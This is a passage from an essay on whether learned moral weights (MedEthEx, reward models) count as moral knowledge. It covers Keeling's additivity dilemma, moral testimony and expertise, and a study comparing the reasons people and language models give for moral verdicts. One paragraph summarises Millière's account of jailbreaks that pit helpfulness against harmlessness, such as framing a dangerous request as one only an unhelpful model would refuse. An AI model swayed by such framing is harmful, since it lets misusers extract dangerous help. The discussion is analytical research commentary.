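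Keeling turns the worry into a proof in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*. He gives each factor a value of +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, multiplies that value by a weight, and adds up the results. He then considers two ordinary patterns. In one, an action is right only if two factors are both present, and in the other, either factor is enough.

| Factors present | Weighted sum | Right if both are needed | Right if either is enough |
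|---|---|---|---|
| Both | w₁ + w₂ | Yes | Yes |
| Only the first | w₁ − w₂ | No | Yes |
| Only the second | w₂ − w₁ | No | Yes |
| Neither | −w₁ − w₂ | No | No |

The two middle sums are the same number with opposite signs. Each pattern requires the same answer in both middle rows, which is possible only if both sums are zero. The model can therefore represent the either-is-enough pattern if a total of zero counts as "right", or the other pattern if zero counts as "not right", but no single version can represent both.

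The MedEthEx principle contains both. Under it, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous *and* either some harm *or* a large benefit is at stake. Yet the weights of 6, 3 and 5 on the altered scale produced the same advice as this principle in all 18 cases. They avoid the dilemma because autonomy always favours accepting by at least 10 points, which sets a threshold the other duties must exceed.

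A statistician would get the same effect by adding a constant to the sum. Keeling argues that no plausible change to the additive model escapes his dilemma. But a constant is harmless for prediction. It is a problem only for someone who claims that the weights are the real strengths of moral reasons, who must then explain what moral fact the constant represents.

### From what experts say to what a doctor should do

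Even if a program correctly predicts that ethicists would accept the religious patient's refusal, it does not follow that the doctor should accept it. Talat and colleagues made this objection to Delphi. Replacing crowd workers with professors of ethics does not remove the problem, because the program would still predict only what people think.

Adding the premise that ethicists are usually right about refusals of this kind closes the gap. Most people readily accept similar premises about doctors and weather forecasters. The verdicts themselves can't support this premise, and philosophers disagree about whether anything else does.

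Part of their debate is about *moral testimony*, believing that something is right or wrong because another person says so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who learns this way that a treaty is unjust, and notes that philosophers usually treat such knowledge as derivative, meaning that someone must first have known it in another way. A nurse who follows MedEthEx relies on the program, which relies on an ethicist. If Ross is right that the ethicist has only a probable opinion about the case, the nurse cannot get anything better from the program.

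Alison Hills argued in 2009 that testimony can pass on moral knowledge but not moral *understanding*, which she thinks matters more. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in their own words and judge a similar case. A nurse who has only been told to accept a refusal can do neither. If the program also shows her the clause about full autonomy, she can at least apply it to the next patient and ask whether it makes sense, whereas a reward model's score of 1.4 gives her no rule to apply. Being able to apply and question a rule is a better argument for readable rules than accuracy, because there is little evidence that they are more accurate.

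Understanding isn't always necessary. A nurse who has to decide within a minute does well to follow a reliable adviser, even if she cannot say why the advice is right. But she may later have to explain the decision to the patient's family, and "the program recommended it" would be a poor explanation.

The debate is also about whether moral experts exist. Sarah McGrath argued in 2011 that we have no independent way to identify them. We can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have to check an ethicist's verdicts against our own moral judgments, which are the ones we hoped to improve. Particularists have a further reason for doubt, because expertise in ethics cannot resemble expertise in law or chemistry if there is no body of moral principles to master. Some particularists still think experience can train a person to see what a situation requires, much as it trains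 a craftsman.

Rawls's account of a competent judge partly answers McGrath, because people can check most of Rawls's criteria, such as knowledge of the facts, without first agreeing on the right verdict. Ethicists may well be better than most people at noticing considerations and spotting contradictions, and both skills can be tested. But someone could have both skills and still give autonomy too much weight, and learned weights depend on how well the experts weigh considerations.

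The Andersons defend the view that moral questions have correct answers by attacking *relativism*, the view that right and wrong depend on what a person or society believes. A relativist, they argue, could not criticize a society whose majority approved of something terrible. They add that people who focus on unsettled issues such as abortion overlook how much people now agree on, such as the wrongness of slavery. The history of slavery supports their view that moral opinion can improve. It also shows that a broad consensus can be badly mistaken, and a program trained at such a time would have learned the mistake.

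### The same verdict for different reasons

If understanding matters, a program must do more than reach the experts' verdict. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and language models that agree on a verdict also agree on the reasons. They selected 500 short moral questions from an existing collection, and three people from a pool of five answered each one. For some types of question, people and models also chose from ten principles adapted from Ross's duties, such as avoiding harm, keeping promises and showing gratitude.

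Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the questions. The principles they chose matched much less often. The table shows the overlap between two judges' choices, which is the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose.

| Type of question | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
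| Whether an everyday action is wrong | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Whether an excuse is reasonable | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The low overlap between people and models is less striking because people barely agreed with each other. The middle column also includes four smaller open models, which may have lowered its figures. The consistent direction of the differences is stronger evidence. When an excuse involved a moral principle, people cited promise-keeping most often, while the models cited it much less and emphasized harm, respect and justice more.

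In one question, a driver claims not to have to pay cash at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant to the toll, while all the models called it morally wrong. The difference would matter if the driver said instead that the car was blue. Someone who cared about relevance would still reject the excuse, but someone who objected only to the theft would have no reason to.

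Machidon and colleagues caution that the principles a model cites may not be what caused its answer. They also treat the majority verdict as a point of comparison, not as the moral truth. Their five annotators shared a broadly Central European background and did not represent the range of philosophical expertise, so the study doesn't show how far models share *experts'* reasons.

Experts can also agree for different reasons. A follower of Ross might accept the patient's refusal of antibiotics out of respect for autonomy, while a utilitarian might accept it because people are happier when they control their own lives. MedEthEx would record both verdicts as support for autonomy. The two experts would disagree once respecting a patient's choice clearly made people less happy overall, but no one could predict that from the recorded verdicts.

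Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that language models lack the ability to deliberate about conflicting norms, which is more basic than having the right reasons. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and people who want to misuse them often succeed by setting these norms against each other. For example, a user might present a dangerous request as one that only an unhelpful model would refuse. Millière thinks people resist such tricks better because they can stop and deliberate about which norm applies and how strong it is. In his view, training has given models only shallow habits of response, and adding a step of written reasoning has not solved the problem.

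The MoReBench experiment, in which an expert's argument for the opposite action usually changed a model's decision, fits this diagnosis. But a model that can be manipulated may still be able to deliberate to some degree, since people who can deliberate also fall for confidence tricks. Millière's argument concerns the models of 2025 and earlier, and later ones may do better. It is also a weaker objection to rules like the one in MedEthEx, because the people who write, read and revise that rule's four clauses can do the deliberating.

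### What would justify a learned principle

The best case for counting learned weights as moral knowledge starts by not requiring certainty. Ross wanted certainty about the general duties, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry suggests that he could give it up and rely on considered convictions, as almost all moral philosophers now do. If considered convictions are enough to support a philosopher's principle, they should be enough to support one that a program found, because where a principle came from has no bearing on whether it is right.

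For reflective equilibrium to support the principle, judges who hold different moral theories would have to reach the same verdicts independently. The principle would have to be short enough for them to examine and give acceptable answers in new cases, preferably ones chosen by its critics. It would also have to survive comparison with rival principles and the arguments for them. A principle that passed all these tests could still be false, but people would have good reason to follow it. If it was also true, many philosophers would be willing to call their belief in it knowledge.

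The MedEthEx principle meets only some of these conditions. Anyone can read it, and law and several moral theories support its main idea, that a doctor should respect a fully autonomous refusal. But the ethicists in the Ethical Turing Test disagreed most about this dilemma, and the rule contradicts itself in many cases outside it. Weights inside a reward model are less likely to meet the conditions, because people can't examine a trade-off they can't state. Developers could estimate the trade-off from the model's choices, as Chandak and colleagues did, and then ask experts whether they would defend it.

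Nobody seems to have tried the test Rawls cared about most, whether a principle can change a judge's mind. Researchers could show the learned rule and the verdicts that produced it to ethicists whose own verdicts went against the rule, and ask them to reconsider. If some of them withdrew their verdicts, the rule would have corrected the opinions it was learned from, which a mere summary of those opinions could not do. If they kept their verdicts and explained what was missing from the rule, the researchers would know which duty to add next.
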